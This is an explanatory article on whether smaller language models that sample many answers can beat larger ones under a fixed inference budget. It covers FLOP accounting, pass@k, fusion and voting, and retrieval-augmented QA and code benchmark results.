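# Why larger language models are not always better under a fixed inference budget

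## How models of different sizes are compared at equal cost

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, picking each piece according to probabilities it computes from all the text so far. Developers usually release these models in families of different sizes. Meta's Llama 3 family, for instance, includes models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. When every model answers each question once, the largest model in a family usually gets the most questions right. It also costs the most to run, and a smaller model can produce dozens of answers for the cost of one from the largest. On some tasks, when those dozens of answers are reduced to a single one, it is right more often than the largest model's only attempt.

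Researchers compare models of different sizes under a fixed inference budget, which is the most computation, time or money they will spend on answering one question with a trained model. The budget excludes training.

The preference for large models is well founded. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its parameters, training data and training computation grow. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that asking a model for many programs was a surprisingly effective way to get one that worked. By 2024, several groups were running models of different sizes on the same budget. Most experiments since then have used open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 generations, released in 2024 and 2025, which newer models have overtaken.

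### What one token costs

A "70B" model has 70 billion parameters. "Small" and "large" are relative, so a 7B model is small next to a 70B model but large next to a 1B one. Models process and generate text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. In the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used, 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

A model processes each token in a forward pass, in which every layer multiplies lists of numbers by its parameters and adds up the products. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, according to the derivation in *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model. A forward pass therefore takes about two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter, or 6 billion for a 3B model and 140 billion for a 70B model. In *The Larger the Better?* (2024), Hassid, Remez and colleagues used a software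 counter to measure 1.69 trillion FLOPs for a 7B model on 128 tokens and 17.6 trillion for a 70B model, close to the 1.79 trillion and 17.9 trillion the rule predicts.

The rule leaves out attention, the operation that lets each token use information from earlier tokens, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. Based on the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, attention increases compute by a fraction of about $n/(12d)$ on average, where $n$ is the length of the text in tokens and $d$ is the model's width (how many numbers represent one token). At a width of 3,072, the increase is less than 1% for a text of 320 tokens and about 6% for one of 2,048 tokens.

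Reading the prompt and writing the answer take roughly the same number of FLOPs per token, but a model reads the whole prompt in parallel and writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the previous one. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that this sequential writing takes up most of the time when a model generates text during reinforcement learning. *LEAP-LLM* (2026) gives separate formulas for the two phases, both with a main term of two FLOPs per parameter per token. The final step, which turns the model's internal values into a prediction over the vocabulary, is counted once for the whole prompt and once for each token of the answer. While reading, the model also stores intermediate values for each token, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them when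 writing.

A dense model uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models are instead mixtures of experts, in which some layers hold many alternative blocks and a router sends each token through a few of them. Only the parameters that a token passes through, called active parameters, count towards FLOPs. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters in total and about 104 billion active ones, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). It therefore needs only about one and a half times as much arithmetic per token as a dense 70B model, but storing all its parameters at 16-bit precision takes about 5.6 terabytes.

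A model's active parameter count depends on whether it includes the input embedding, a table in which the model looks up the starting numbers for each token. This lookup takes no multiplication. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with 31.75 billion parameters, of which 3.31 billion are active without the input embedding and 3.75 billion with it. The difference matters more for smaller models. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) warns that equal active counts do not mean equal FLOPs across dense and mixture-of-experts models. In the larger of its two mixture-of-experts models, the input and output tables make up about 197 million of the 302 million parameters counted as active.

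### Many answers, then one

Repeated sampling means drawing several independent answers to the same question from one model. The answers differ because the model picks its tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. Chen and colleagues found that a model with 679 million parameters did best at temperature 0.2 with one attempt and at 0.8 with 100. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, so a large batch is more likely to contain at least one success.

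Coverage, also written pass@k, is the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. Drawing exactly $k$ answers and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate, so researchers draw a larger number $n$, count the right ones, $c$, and compute for each question

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over all questions. The fraction is the probability that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ without replacement are all wrong. If 20 of 200 answers are right, pass@1 is 0.10 and pass@10 is 0.66. Chen and colleagues warned against the obvious shortcut, $1-(1-c/n)^k$, because it is biased. It comes out too low on average, and badly so when $n$ is close to $k$: for ten answers of which one is right, it puts pass@10 at 0.65, although the ten plainly contain a success.

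High coverage is easy to get if k has no limit. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) points out that any model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually write the right answer to every question. But a user needs one answer, so one of the samples must be selected. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes the success of the whole procedure depend on both coverage and the quality of selection.

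The experiments use one of four methods to choose a final answer from the samples. A checker reliably tells right answers from wrong ones, as a set of unit tests does for a program or a proof checker does for a formal proof. With a perfect checker, accuracy equals coverage. Majority voting takes the most common answer, which requires answers short enough to match one another. A reward model is a separate model trained to score answers or steps of reasoning, and the user either keeps the top-scoring answer or weights the votes by score. In fusion, a model reads all the sampled answers and writes a final one. That answer can in principle be right even when every sample is wrong, so coverage is a strict upper limit on accuracy only for the other three methods.

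The benefit of making several attempts depends heavily on how one is chosen, and this choice is the weak point when no checker exists. In an early example from 2021, Chen and colleagues tested the code model Codex-S on 164 short programming problems. It solved 37.7% with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, choosing a program that passed the unit tests raised this to 77.5%, while choosing the program to which the model gave the highest average probability raised it to only 44.5%.

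### How many small answers one large answer buys

The equal-cost sample count, $K$, is the number of answers a small model can produce for the cost of one answer from a large model. It equals the ratio of the two model sizes only if the small model processes the prompt again for every answer. All the samples can instead start from the same KV cache, so Brown and colleagues count the prompt's cost once, however many answers follow. *AgentTTS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does the same and derives a general conversion between models. For one answer from the large model on the same task, the conversion is as follows.

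Let the small model have $M$ active parameters and the large one $aM$. The prompt has $P$ tokens and each answer $D$ tokens. Ignoring attention, the large model's one answer costs $2aM(P+D)$ FLOPs, and $K$ answers from the small model cost $2M(P+KD)$. Setting the two equal gives $a(P+D) = P+KD$. Dividing by $D$ and writing $r$ for $P/D$, the ratio of prompt tokens to answer tokens, leaves

$$K = a + r(a-1).$$

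The first term, $a$, is the size ratio, which is 23.3 for a 70B model and a 3B model. The second term is added because the small model processes the prompt only once and uses much less compute to do so than the large model. The prompt and answer lengths in the table are averages that Wang and colleagues list for tasks in their experiments.

| Task | Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | r | K, 70B against 3B | Cost of each further answer, as a share of the first |
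|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (ChatDev) | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 | 46 | 50% |
| Answering from a knowledge graph (WebQSP) | 128 | 64 | 2 | 68 | 33% |
| Answering from retrieved passages (2WikiMultiHopQA) | 256 | 64 | 4 | 113 | 20% |
| Finding the relevant passages (2WikiMultiHopQA) | 2,048 | 128 | 16 | 381 | 6% |

Without a shared prompt, K would be about 23 in every row. Resampling is cheap, then, when a short answer follows a longer prompt, and a task of that shape gives the small model far more attempts than the sizes of the two models suggest. Whether it can do anything useful with 381 attempts is a separate matter. (Wang and colleagues' own lookup table has 68, 115 and 791 for the last three rows. Those figures count passes of the 3B model on the shortest task, 128 tokens in and 64 out, and not answers to the task in question.)

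Several things reduce K in practice. The formula assumes that both models write answers of equal length; if the small model's answers are twice as long, K halves. It also assumes that the large model writes only one answer. If the large model instead writes ten answers to the 256-token prompt, the compute for reading the prompt is spread over all ten, and K falls from 113 to about 32 small-model answers for each large-model answer. The formula also leaves out attention, which takes a slightly larger share of the compute in the narrower model, so it overstates K a little, mostly for long prompts. Wang and colleagues estimate that attention is typically under 1% of the total, which fits the short prompts better than the 2,048-token one.

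The compute used for selection is easier to overlook. Voting takes almost none, and a checker uses ordinary computing time. Fusion, however, makes the model read everything it has just written, and reading a token takes as much compute as writing one. Wang and colleagues select by fusion but leave the fusing pass out of their conversion. Counting it against the budget would reduce the 113 answers in the table to roughly 55. A reward model also has to read all the answers, and the one Brown and colleagues used has 8 billion parameters, so scoring a 3B model's answers with it would take more compute than writing them did.

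### FLOPs, time, price and tokens

FLOPs are convenient because anyone can calculate them from a parameter count, but Brown and colleagues concede that they are a crude measure. Researchers also compare models by wall-clock time, price or number of tokens. The amount of output from a small model that counts as equal to a given amount from a large one depends on the measure.

Hassid and colleagues measured both FLOPs and time for Code Llama, a 2023 family of programming models. The 70B model used 10.4 times the FLOPs of the 7B model but took 14.2 times as long on a machine with eight A100 chips, so a time budget allows more answers from the 7B model than a FLOPs budget does. A price budget can allow fewer. At the rates Wang and colleagues quote from the hosting company Together AI, a million tokens cost 88 cents with Llama 3.1 70B and 6 cents with Llama 3.2 3B. The price ratio is therefore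 14.7, while the ratio of parameter counts is 23.3. With 14.7 in place of $a$, the task with 256 prompt tokens allows 69 answers from the 3B model for the price of one from the 70B model. If the provider bills the prompt again with each request, the number falls to about 15.

Time can mean how long a user waits for an answer or how many hours of machine use the answer takes. A provider can shorten the wait at a higher cost per token, and *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models this trade-off as depending on the number of chips and the number of requests per batch. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025) found in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* that spreading a 14B model over four chips made it only 1.7 times faster on average, so each token used about 2.4 times as much chip time. In the same tests, a 1.5B model ran slower on several chips than on one.

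Token counts are suitable for comparisons within one model. They are less suitable between models because a token from a 70B model takes more compute than one from a 3B model, and because the count depends on how each model tokenizes text. For example, Chen and colleagues reduced the number of tokens needed to represent program code by about 30% just by adding tokens for runs of spaces.

Which model performs better on an equal inference budget can depend on how the budget is measured, so a comparison needs to state the measure. In *Kinetics*, Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen3 models on competition mathematics. Small models with many attempts appeared most efficient when only FLOPs were counted, but a 14B model with fewer attempts did better when reading the KV cache was counted too.

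With a currency fixed, the problem has a compact form. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, state it as a choice of model size, number of generated tokens and inference strategy that minimises the error rate at a given number of FLOPs. In the terms used above, one chooses a model $m$, a number of samples $k$ and a selection method $s$ to

$$\text{maximise } \text{accuracy}(m, k, s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{cost}(m, k, s) \le C,$$

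where $C$ is the inference budget and accuracy is the share of final answers that are right. For short answers the usual test is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it equals the reference answer. Wu and colleagues require the whole budget to go, with an equals sign where the formula here has "at most". The looser condition is safer, because accuracy often reaches saturation, the point beyond which more samples no longer raise it, and the best choice may then leave part of the budget unspent.

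## Short answers drawn from retrieved passages

A small model has a good chance of outperforming a larger one on the same inference budget when the answer is only a few words long and already appears in the retrieved text. Resampling such short answers also uses little of the budget. In 2025 Wang and colleagues, whose cost conversion appears in the previous section, tested this case together with the retrieval step.

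The main dataset is 2WikiMultiHopQA, a collection of questions that each need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. For example, finding where a film's director was born might take one passage that names the director and another that gives the birthplace. For each question, a first model picks the relevant passages from 100 candidates, reading about 2,048 tokens and writing 128. A second model then answers from the chosen passages alone, reading about 256 tokens and writing 64.

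Retrieval F1 measures performance on the first step. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of picked passages that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant passages that the model picked). An answer counts as right only if it matches exactly.

Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters to find the passages, and Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters to answer the questions. They chose the family that did best at each step and varied only the size within it. Model family therefore doesn't affect comparisons of size within a step, but any comparison between the two steps is also a comparison between Qwen and Llama. They drew up to 90 samples from a model at a temperature of 0.9 and had the same model combine them into one answer.

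### Answering from good passages

When retrieval F1 was near 0.8, the 3B and 8B models scored higher than the 70B model at budgets below about $10^{14}$ FLOPs. One answer from the 70B model takes 2 × 70 billion × 320 FLOPs, or $4.5 \times 10^{13}$. The 70B model can't answer on a smaller budget, so the smaller models outscored actual answers from it only between $4.5 \times 10^{13}$ and $10^{14}$ FLOPs, where it can generate one to seven answers. The 8B model reached its best score with 10 samples, which together took about a third of the compute of one answer from the 70B model. Small models were still the better choice on small budgets when Wang and colleagues measured cost by a hosting company's prices.

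These costs leave out fusion, as the budgets in the paper confirm. Wang and colleagues put 90 samples from the 8B model near $10^{14}$ FLOPs, and sampling alone comes to $9.6 \times 10^{13}$. Fusion would bring the total to $1.9 \times 10^{14}$. For a model with $M$ parameters, a prompt of $P$ tokens and $k$ samples of $D$ tokens, the full cost is about

$$2M\,\big[(P + kD) + (kD + D)\big],$$

plus a little for the fusion instructions. At 90 samples the model writes 5,760 tokens and then reads all of them again, which nearly doubles the bill. The table gives the cost of some settings as a share of one answer from the 70B model.

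| Model and samples | Sampling only | With fusion |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, 10 samples | 12% | 21% |
| 3B, 90 samples | 81% | 159% |
| 8B, 10 samples | 32% | 57% |
| 8B, 20 samples | 55% | 103% |
| 8B, 90 samples | 215% | 423% |

So the omission doesn't overturn the result at 10 samples, where both small models still use much less compute than the large model uses for one answer. It does matter at higher sample counts, and it also affects the 70B model, which can produce only three fused answers with $10^{14}$ FLOPs instead of seven unfused ones.

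How much the small models gain from resampling is easiest to see in a separate test of temperature. Wang and colleagues fixed the passages found by the 72B model and varied the number of samples from the 3B model. These are its exact-match scores:

| Temperature | 1 sample | 10 | 30 | 60 | 90 | Mean of nine runs, 10 to 90 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
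| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

All the scores are multiples of 0.02, which is consistent with a set of 50 questions, the number Wang and colleagues used in their searches. With 50 questions and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 50}$, or about 0.06. At a temperature of 0.9, the score falls from 0.78 with 20 samples to 0.72 with 30, a difference of three questions, and returns to 0.78 with 40. The rise from 0.66 to 0.78 is a difference of six questions. All nine runs with 10 or more samples scored at least 0.72, so the rise is unlikely to be due to one lucky run, although its size could be rather different on another 50 questions.

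The position of the peak is much less certain. Wang and colleagues write that the 3B model peaks at 10 samples, at about $2 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPs. By their formula, ten samples from a 3B model use only $5 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs, and the higher figure is closer to what the 8B model uses. Elsewhere they treat 50 samples as the best setting for the 3B model, and it scored highest at 60 in the temperature test. They did not report variance for any experiment because of the computation required.

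The design probably favours the small models because everything ran at a temperature of 0.9, including the 70B model's single answers. That temperature suits repeated sampling but may hurt single answers. The 3B model's single answer scored 0.70 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.66 at 0.9, which is a difference of only two questions out of 50 but in the expected direction. A fairer test would let the large model answer at the temperature that works best for it.

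### When the passages are poor

The small models' advantage depends on retrieval quality. At a retrieval F1 of 0.6, the 8B model's score peaked at 20 samples. At an F1 of 0.35, its score was still rising at 90 samples, and the best scores of the 3B and 8B models were below the 70B model's worst score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the answering model having to make up for missing information, which larger models do better.

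*Recall Is Not Enough* (Bala, 2026) supports this with results from HotpotQA, another multi-hop dataset. Bala gave a Qwen2.5 3B model only about 160 tokens of evidence per question and checked whether the evidence contained the correct answer. Among questions for which the search had found all the relevant passages, the model matched the reference 50% of the time when the answer was still present after the passages were shortened to fit the limit, and 11% of the time when it was not. Some passages counted as missing the answer contained it in other words, so the true gap may be somewhat different, but it seems unlikely to disappear.

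A little algebra shows why the winner can change so completely. Suppose the passages contain the answer for a share $q$ of the questions. A model is right with probability $e$ when the answer is there and $m$ when it isn't, so its accuracy is $qe + (1-q)m$. The small model wins if

$$q\,(e_{\text{small}} - e_{\text{large}}) > (1-q)\,(m_{\text{large}} - m_{\text{small}}).$$

If resampling puts the small model 4 points ahead when the retrieved passages contain the answer, and it trails by 20 points when they don't, it scores higher overall only if $q$, the share of questions whose passages contain the answer, is above 0.83. These numbers are invented, and retrieval F1 is not the same as $q$. When the search misses passages, the model must rely on facts stored in its parameters, and larger models store more of them, so a small lead in extraction is quickly lost. If the small model lacks the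 fact, additional samples are mostly guesses.

The later peak at an F1 of 0.6 is consistent with the same explanation. If the passages contain only part of the evidence, a smaller share of the samples will be right, so the model needs more samples before the right answer appears often enough for fusion to use it. This is only a plausible interpretation, because Wang and colleagues did not measure coverage.

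Larger models also seem to handle poorly organized evidence better. *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support* (2026) compared models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA. All three did better when the supporting passages came first than with the raw text, but some of the gaps were smaller for the larger models. Bala tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. A more careful way of choosing the evidence clearly beat a good hand-tuned rule only for a small model with a tight limit on evidence, while for larger models the two were about equal.

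### How well small models extract answers

Wang and colleagues think small models do well at the answering step because it is mostly extracting information from the passages, which small models can do and which improves with repeated sampling. The increase from 0.66 to 0.78 supports the claim that sampling helps. Other studies have tested whether small models can extract the information well, with mixed results.

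*GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a benchmark built on intelligence reports, tested six Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on 250 questions. The models answered from the correct passages, and another model graded their answers. Medium-sized models averaged 2.53 overall and small ones 2.35. Qwen3 8B had the highest correctness score, 2.66, ahead of much larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B. The small models' main weakness was refusing to answer far more often. Repeated sampling could help if a model refuses on some attempts and answers on others.

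*Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for questions about research papers. Small models came close to larger systems when the search was good, especially on tasks that required answers with citations. The paper still describes search and model size as complementary, and results were weaker when the collection of papers didn't match the field of the questions.

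The strongest evidence against easy extraction comes from Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*. Pandey first asked each model the questions without any passages, then gave it passages that included one with the correct answer somewhere in its text. On questions that the models had failed on their own, Qwen2.5 models still gave an exact match only rarely:

| Qwen2.5 model | Exact match with an answer-bearing passage | 95% interval |
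|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 10.0% | 7.8–12.2% |
| 3B | 12.8% | 10.5–15.5% |
| 7B | 14.6% | 11.9–17.6% |

The passages even made the 7B model worse on questions it had answered correctly without them, where its accuracy fell to 58%. Across both groups of questions, the 3B model's accuracy works out to about 18%, compared with 64% to 70% for a single answer from the 3B Llama model in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

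Part of this difference comes from Pandey's method. The passages came from a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia, but 756 of the 1,000 questions had a passage containing the answer. Articles that support the answer would rarely be in so small a sample, so many of these passages probably contained the right name or number by coincidence. A passage that mentions Paris doesn't help a model work out where a particular director was born, so it is reasonable to refuse to answer from it, as the 7B model did in 24% of its failures. For the HotpotQA questions, even a relevant passage might supply only one of the two facts needed. The models also ran with parameters compressed to 4 bits. A more lenient scoring method raises the 7B model's score from 14.6% to about 21%.

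Pandey's results are therefore a reason for caution about passages that contain the answer without supporting it. When the passages do support it, 3B to 8B models extract it fairly well, judging by Bala's 50% and the scores in Wang and colleagues' experiment. They are still well short of perfect, so resampling could help.

### Why larger models find passages better

In the passage-finding step, by contrast, Qwen2.5 72B had the best retrieval F1, and extra samples barely helped the smaller models. Compute was not what limited them. Each extra sample takes so little compute compared with reading a 2,048-token prompt that even 90 samples from the 7B model used only about 60% as much as a single pass of the 72B model, not counting fusion.

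Wang and colleagues attribute the large model's lead to long-context understanding, but 2,048 tokens is short by current standards. *ATLAS* (2026) tests models on texts of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. A better check is to compare how accuracy falls with length across different sizes of one model family. The table shows scores on RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding planted facts and tracing references in a long text. The scores for models of 4B parameters and above come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and were measured without long reasoning before the answer. The 1.7B scores come from *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), whose test conditions may differ.

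| Qwen3 model | 4K tokens | 16K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 87.4 | 81.0 | 51.5 | 11.0 |
| 4B | 95.1 | 91.0 | 77.8 | 66.0 |
| 8B | 96.3 | 91.8 | 82.1 | 77.4 |
| 14B | 98.0 | 96.4 | 94.0 | 85.1 |
| 32B | 98.4 | 96.2 | 91.8 | 85.6 |
| 235B (22B active) | 97.7 | 96.4 | 93.3 | 90.6 |

Model size matters a lot at 128,000 tokens, but at 4,000 tokens, twice the length of Wang and colleagues' prompt, the 4B model is within about three points of the 32B model. The gap is also small in the Qwen2.5 generation, which they used for finding passages. *LoongRL* (2025) reports scores at 4,000 tokens of 95.2 for Qwen2.5 7B and 96.3 for the 14B model. If length were the main difficulty, the 7B model should have had little trouble with the passages.

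The figure of 2,048 tokens may be too low, because it leaves about 20 tokens for each of the 100 candidates, enough for a short sentence but not for a paragraph. Every length that Wang and colleagues list is a power of two, so the figures are evidently rough. If the candidates were paragraphs of 100 tokens, the prompt would have been around 10,000 tokens, and each attempt at this step would have taken about five times as much compute to read. Even so, Qwen2.5 7B scored 93.7 on RULER at 8,000 tokens and 92.3 at 16,000.

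Even a short text can be hard for a model when the question shares few words with the sentence that answers it. On NoLiMa, which tests such questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 36.7% at 4,000 tokens and Qwen3 4B scored 30.6%, according to *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026). The same 7B model scores 95 on RULER at that length. Multi-hop questions pose a similar difficulty. If a question asks where a film's director was born, the passage that gives the birthplace need not mention the film, so a model can recognise it as relevant only after finding the director's name in another passage.

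The number of facts to combine may matter too. The *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) compared the ordinary 72B model, trained on texts of at most 32,000 tokens, with a 14B model trained for texts of up to a million. The 72B model did better at every length tested on LV-Eval, which requires models to understand many pieces of evidence at once. Yet the long-context 14B model scored 92.2 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, where *LoongRL* reports 73.6 for the ordinary 14B model. Training can make up for much of small models' weakness on long texts, but here it did not do so for combining evidence.

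Studies disagree on whether larger models handle context better. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory for models that take both images and text, found that they did in the Qwen3-VL family, where the 8B model kept 71% of its accuracy as the context grew and the 235B model kept 90%. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models on documents totalling 32,000 tokens or more and found that a model's family was a better predictor than its size of how well it avoided inventing facts. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025), earlier conversation lowered the accuracy of large and small GPT models by about the same amount, while Claude Sonnet lost 7% and the smaller Claude Haiku lost 3.5%. These tasks are quite different from picking passages, but the results are a reason not to assume that a larger model will handle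 long contexts better.

A direct test would divide the 100 candidates into, say, four lists of 25 and run the 7B model on each. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) argues that splitting a text this way limits the errors caused by length if the task depends little on connections between the parts. If the 7B model caught up with the 72B model on shorter lists, length would be the problem. If it still missed the passages that make sense only in combination, reasoning across passages would be the better explanation. Wang and colleagues did not run this test, but on the evidence above, reasoning across passages seems the more likely explanation.

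### Fusing many answers with a small model

Wang and colleagues report that accuracy in the answering step often fluctuates or declines beyond a model's best number of samples. They suggest that fusion gets harder as the number of candidates grows, and that small models handle it less well than large ones. In the temperature test, however, the 3B model's scores level off without clearly falling. At a temperature of 0.9, they average 0.77 both for 10 to 50 samples and for 60 to 90.

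Fusion can do harm. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) gave Qwen3 4B four earlier solutions to each competition mathematics problem and asked for a final answer. The paper compared this method with a vote among the four solutions and with having the model solve the problem again without seeing them.

| Correct solutions among the four | Fusion | New attempt | Voting |
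|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When all four solutions were wrong, reading them made the model less accurate than starting afresh. Even solutions to unrelated problems lowered its accuracy by 16 points. With two or more correct solutions, voting scored higher than fusion, but the difference could be chance. When only one solution was correct, fusion did much better than voting, but there were too few problems to confirm statistically that it also beat starting afresh. The experiment covers only one model and 60 problems, and it used four long solutions rather than 90 short answers.

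Fusion may stop helping because most of the questions that remain wrong after ten samples are presumably ones on which most samples are wrong, so further samples add mostly wrong answers to the model's input. A larger model would have fewer such questions, so it could appear to handle fusion better without being any better at it.

Size alone does not determine a model's skill at fusion. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to combine solutions, training that Wang and colleagues' models did not have. The trained model's accuracy rose faster with the number of candidates than majority voting's did, and its gains were largest when few of the candidates agreed.

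Wang and colleagues' instructions to the model may have made matters worse. In the fusion prompt, they ask for a "refined, accurate, and comprehensive reply" and tell the model not to simply repeat the answers it has been given. But when the reference answer is a name, exact match rewards repeating the correct one. Majority voting was the obvious alternative for such short answers, but they did not include it in their comparison.

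They also always used the same model to write the samples and fuse them, so a poor result could come from either task. Having the 70B model fuse the 3B model's answers would separate the two. Running the system this way would take a lot of compute, however, because the 70B model has to process about 700 tokens to fuse ten 64-token answers, more than twice as many as it needs to answer the question itself.

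### The other five datasets

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments on five more datasets and reported similar trends. HotpotQA is the closest to 2WikiMultiHopQA, with the same two steps, models and typical lengths. In ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) and WebQSP, the first model picks facts from a knowledge graph, a database of statements such as "this person directed that film", and the second uses them to answer the question. These two datasets extend the result beyond ordinary prose, but the answers are still short and come from supplied material.

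TaskBench and ChatDev are less like extraction. In TaskBench, Llama 8B and 70B models divide a user's request into smaller tasks, choose software tools for them and fill in each tool's settings. In the last step, the model writes 2,048 tokens from a 1,024-token prompt, so the budget for one attempt by the 70B model covers only about 13 by the 8B model, compared with 40 for a question from 2WikiMultiHopQA. In ChatDev, 3B and 70B models write and test a program. Another model then converts the program and the written requirements into lists of numbers, and the score measures how similar the lists are, regardless of whether the program works. Every search method Wang and colleagues tried finished with a score of 0.74 or 0.75, so ChatDev is little help in judging which model is better.

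### Dividing one budget between the two steps

A fixed budget has to cover both steps, which favour different models. Wang and colleagues measure budgets in units of about $3.8 \times 10^{11}$ FLOPs, roughly the compute a 3B model needs to write one 64-token answer. In one example, they allow 850 units per question from 2WikiMultiHopQA.

A single pass of the 72B model over the candidate passages uses 814 units of the 850-unit budget and leaves 36. One answer from the 70B model takes 115 units and fifty answers from the 3B model take 52, so neither option fits. Fifteen answers from the 3B model take 17, for a total of 831, and this was one of the best allocations the search found. Fusing the fifteen answers takes about 16 more units, plus a few for the instructions, which uses up almost exactly the whole budget.

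Another allocation, with five samples from the 32B model to find passages and 20 answers from the 3B model, did equally well. It used 446 + 22 = 468 units, or roughly 620 with fusion at both steps. A tie on 50 questions is weak evidence, but it weakens the case for always giving the first step to the largest model, since five attempts from a model less than half its size may do as well.

In the 831-unit plan, finding the passages takes 98% of the compute. Replacing the 3B model's fifteen answers with one from the 70B model would raise the total by only 12%. A less compute-intensive way of finding passages would save much more than any change to the answering step. Most search systems already use one, an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers once, in advance, and then has to process only the question each time someone asks one. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented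 Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025) tested embedding models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The larger ones found more of the relevant passages, though the gains diminished with size for the standard kind. In *GeopoliticalQA*, the best embedding models only matched BM25, a much older method based on shared keywords. Neither work compares embedding models or BM25 with a 72B model that reads all the candidates, and both methods could well miss the second passage of a multi-hop question. If they did, the 70B model would again be the better choice for answering.

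Trying every allocation is impractical, since three steps with two models each can already give 1.8 million combinations. Wang and colleagues therefore built AgentTTS, which uses OpenAI's o3-mini to search for good ones. AgentTTS first compares the models at each step, giving each as much compute as one pass of the largest would take, and o3-mini turns the results into written guidelines. It then proposes new allocations, tests them on 50 questions and revises the guidelines. Its instructions are to look for the point of saturation and to balance the needs of the different steps. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, AgentTTS found the best known allocation in 2.5 hours. Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that predicts promising settings from the scores so far, did not find it in 50 trials. On 500 new questions, the allocation from AgentTTS scored 0.72 and the one from Bayesian optimisation 0.60, with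 a standard error of about 0.02 for each score, so the gap is well beyond the error. However, Bayesian optimisation was a weak baseline here, since random search reached 0.66. On the other five datasets, AgentTTS scored between 0 and 0.04 higher than Bayesian optimisation.

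## Programs and proofs that can be checked automatically

Programs and formal proofs can often be checked automatically. When they can, accuracy equals coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. A small model therefore does better than a large one if its many samples are more likely to include a correct answer than the large model's few. In two 2024 studies that compared models at equal inference budgets, small models did better on easier problems, but the smallest ones tended to fall behind on harder programming problems.

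### Code Llama with unit tests

Hassid and colleagues compared the four sizes of Code Llama on Python problems. They define accuracy at a fixed budget as the coverage a model reaches with as many samples as the budget allows:

$$\text{pass}_{\text{flops}}@f = \text{pass}@k, \quad \text{where } k = \max\{k' : \text{flops}(k') \le f\}.$$

A second version has seconds in place of FLOPs. The times in the table are for about 1,000 examples.

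| Model | FLOPs (trillions) | Relative to 7B | Time (seconds) | Relative to 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.69 | 1.0 | 395 | 1.0 |
| 13B | 3.29 | 1.95 | 667 | 1.69 |
| 34B | 8.58 | 5.1 | 2,994 | 7.6 |
| 70B | 17.60 | 10.4 | 5,605 | 14.2 |

The study used three benchmarks. HumanEval has 164 functions to complete from a description, and MBPP has 500 short programming tasks. APPS has 5,000 problems at three levels: introductory, interview and competition. A program counts as correct if it passes all the unit tests for its problem.

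On HumanEval and MBPP, the 7B and 13B models beat the 34B and 70B models at every budget, by 5 to 15 points when the budget was small. For example, 16 samples from the 13B model took slightly less time than two from the 70B model and solved 77.0% of HumanEval, compared with 61.1% for the 70B model. The lead shrank as budgets grew, and at a budget equal to 64 samples from the 70B model, the 7B model was only about a point ahead. Llama 3 8B also beat Llama 3 70B on both benchmarks at every budget.

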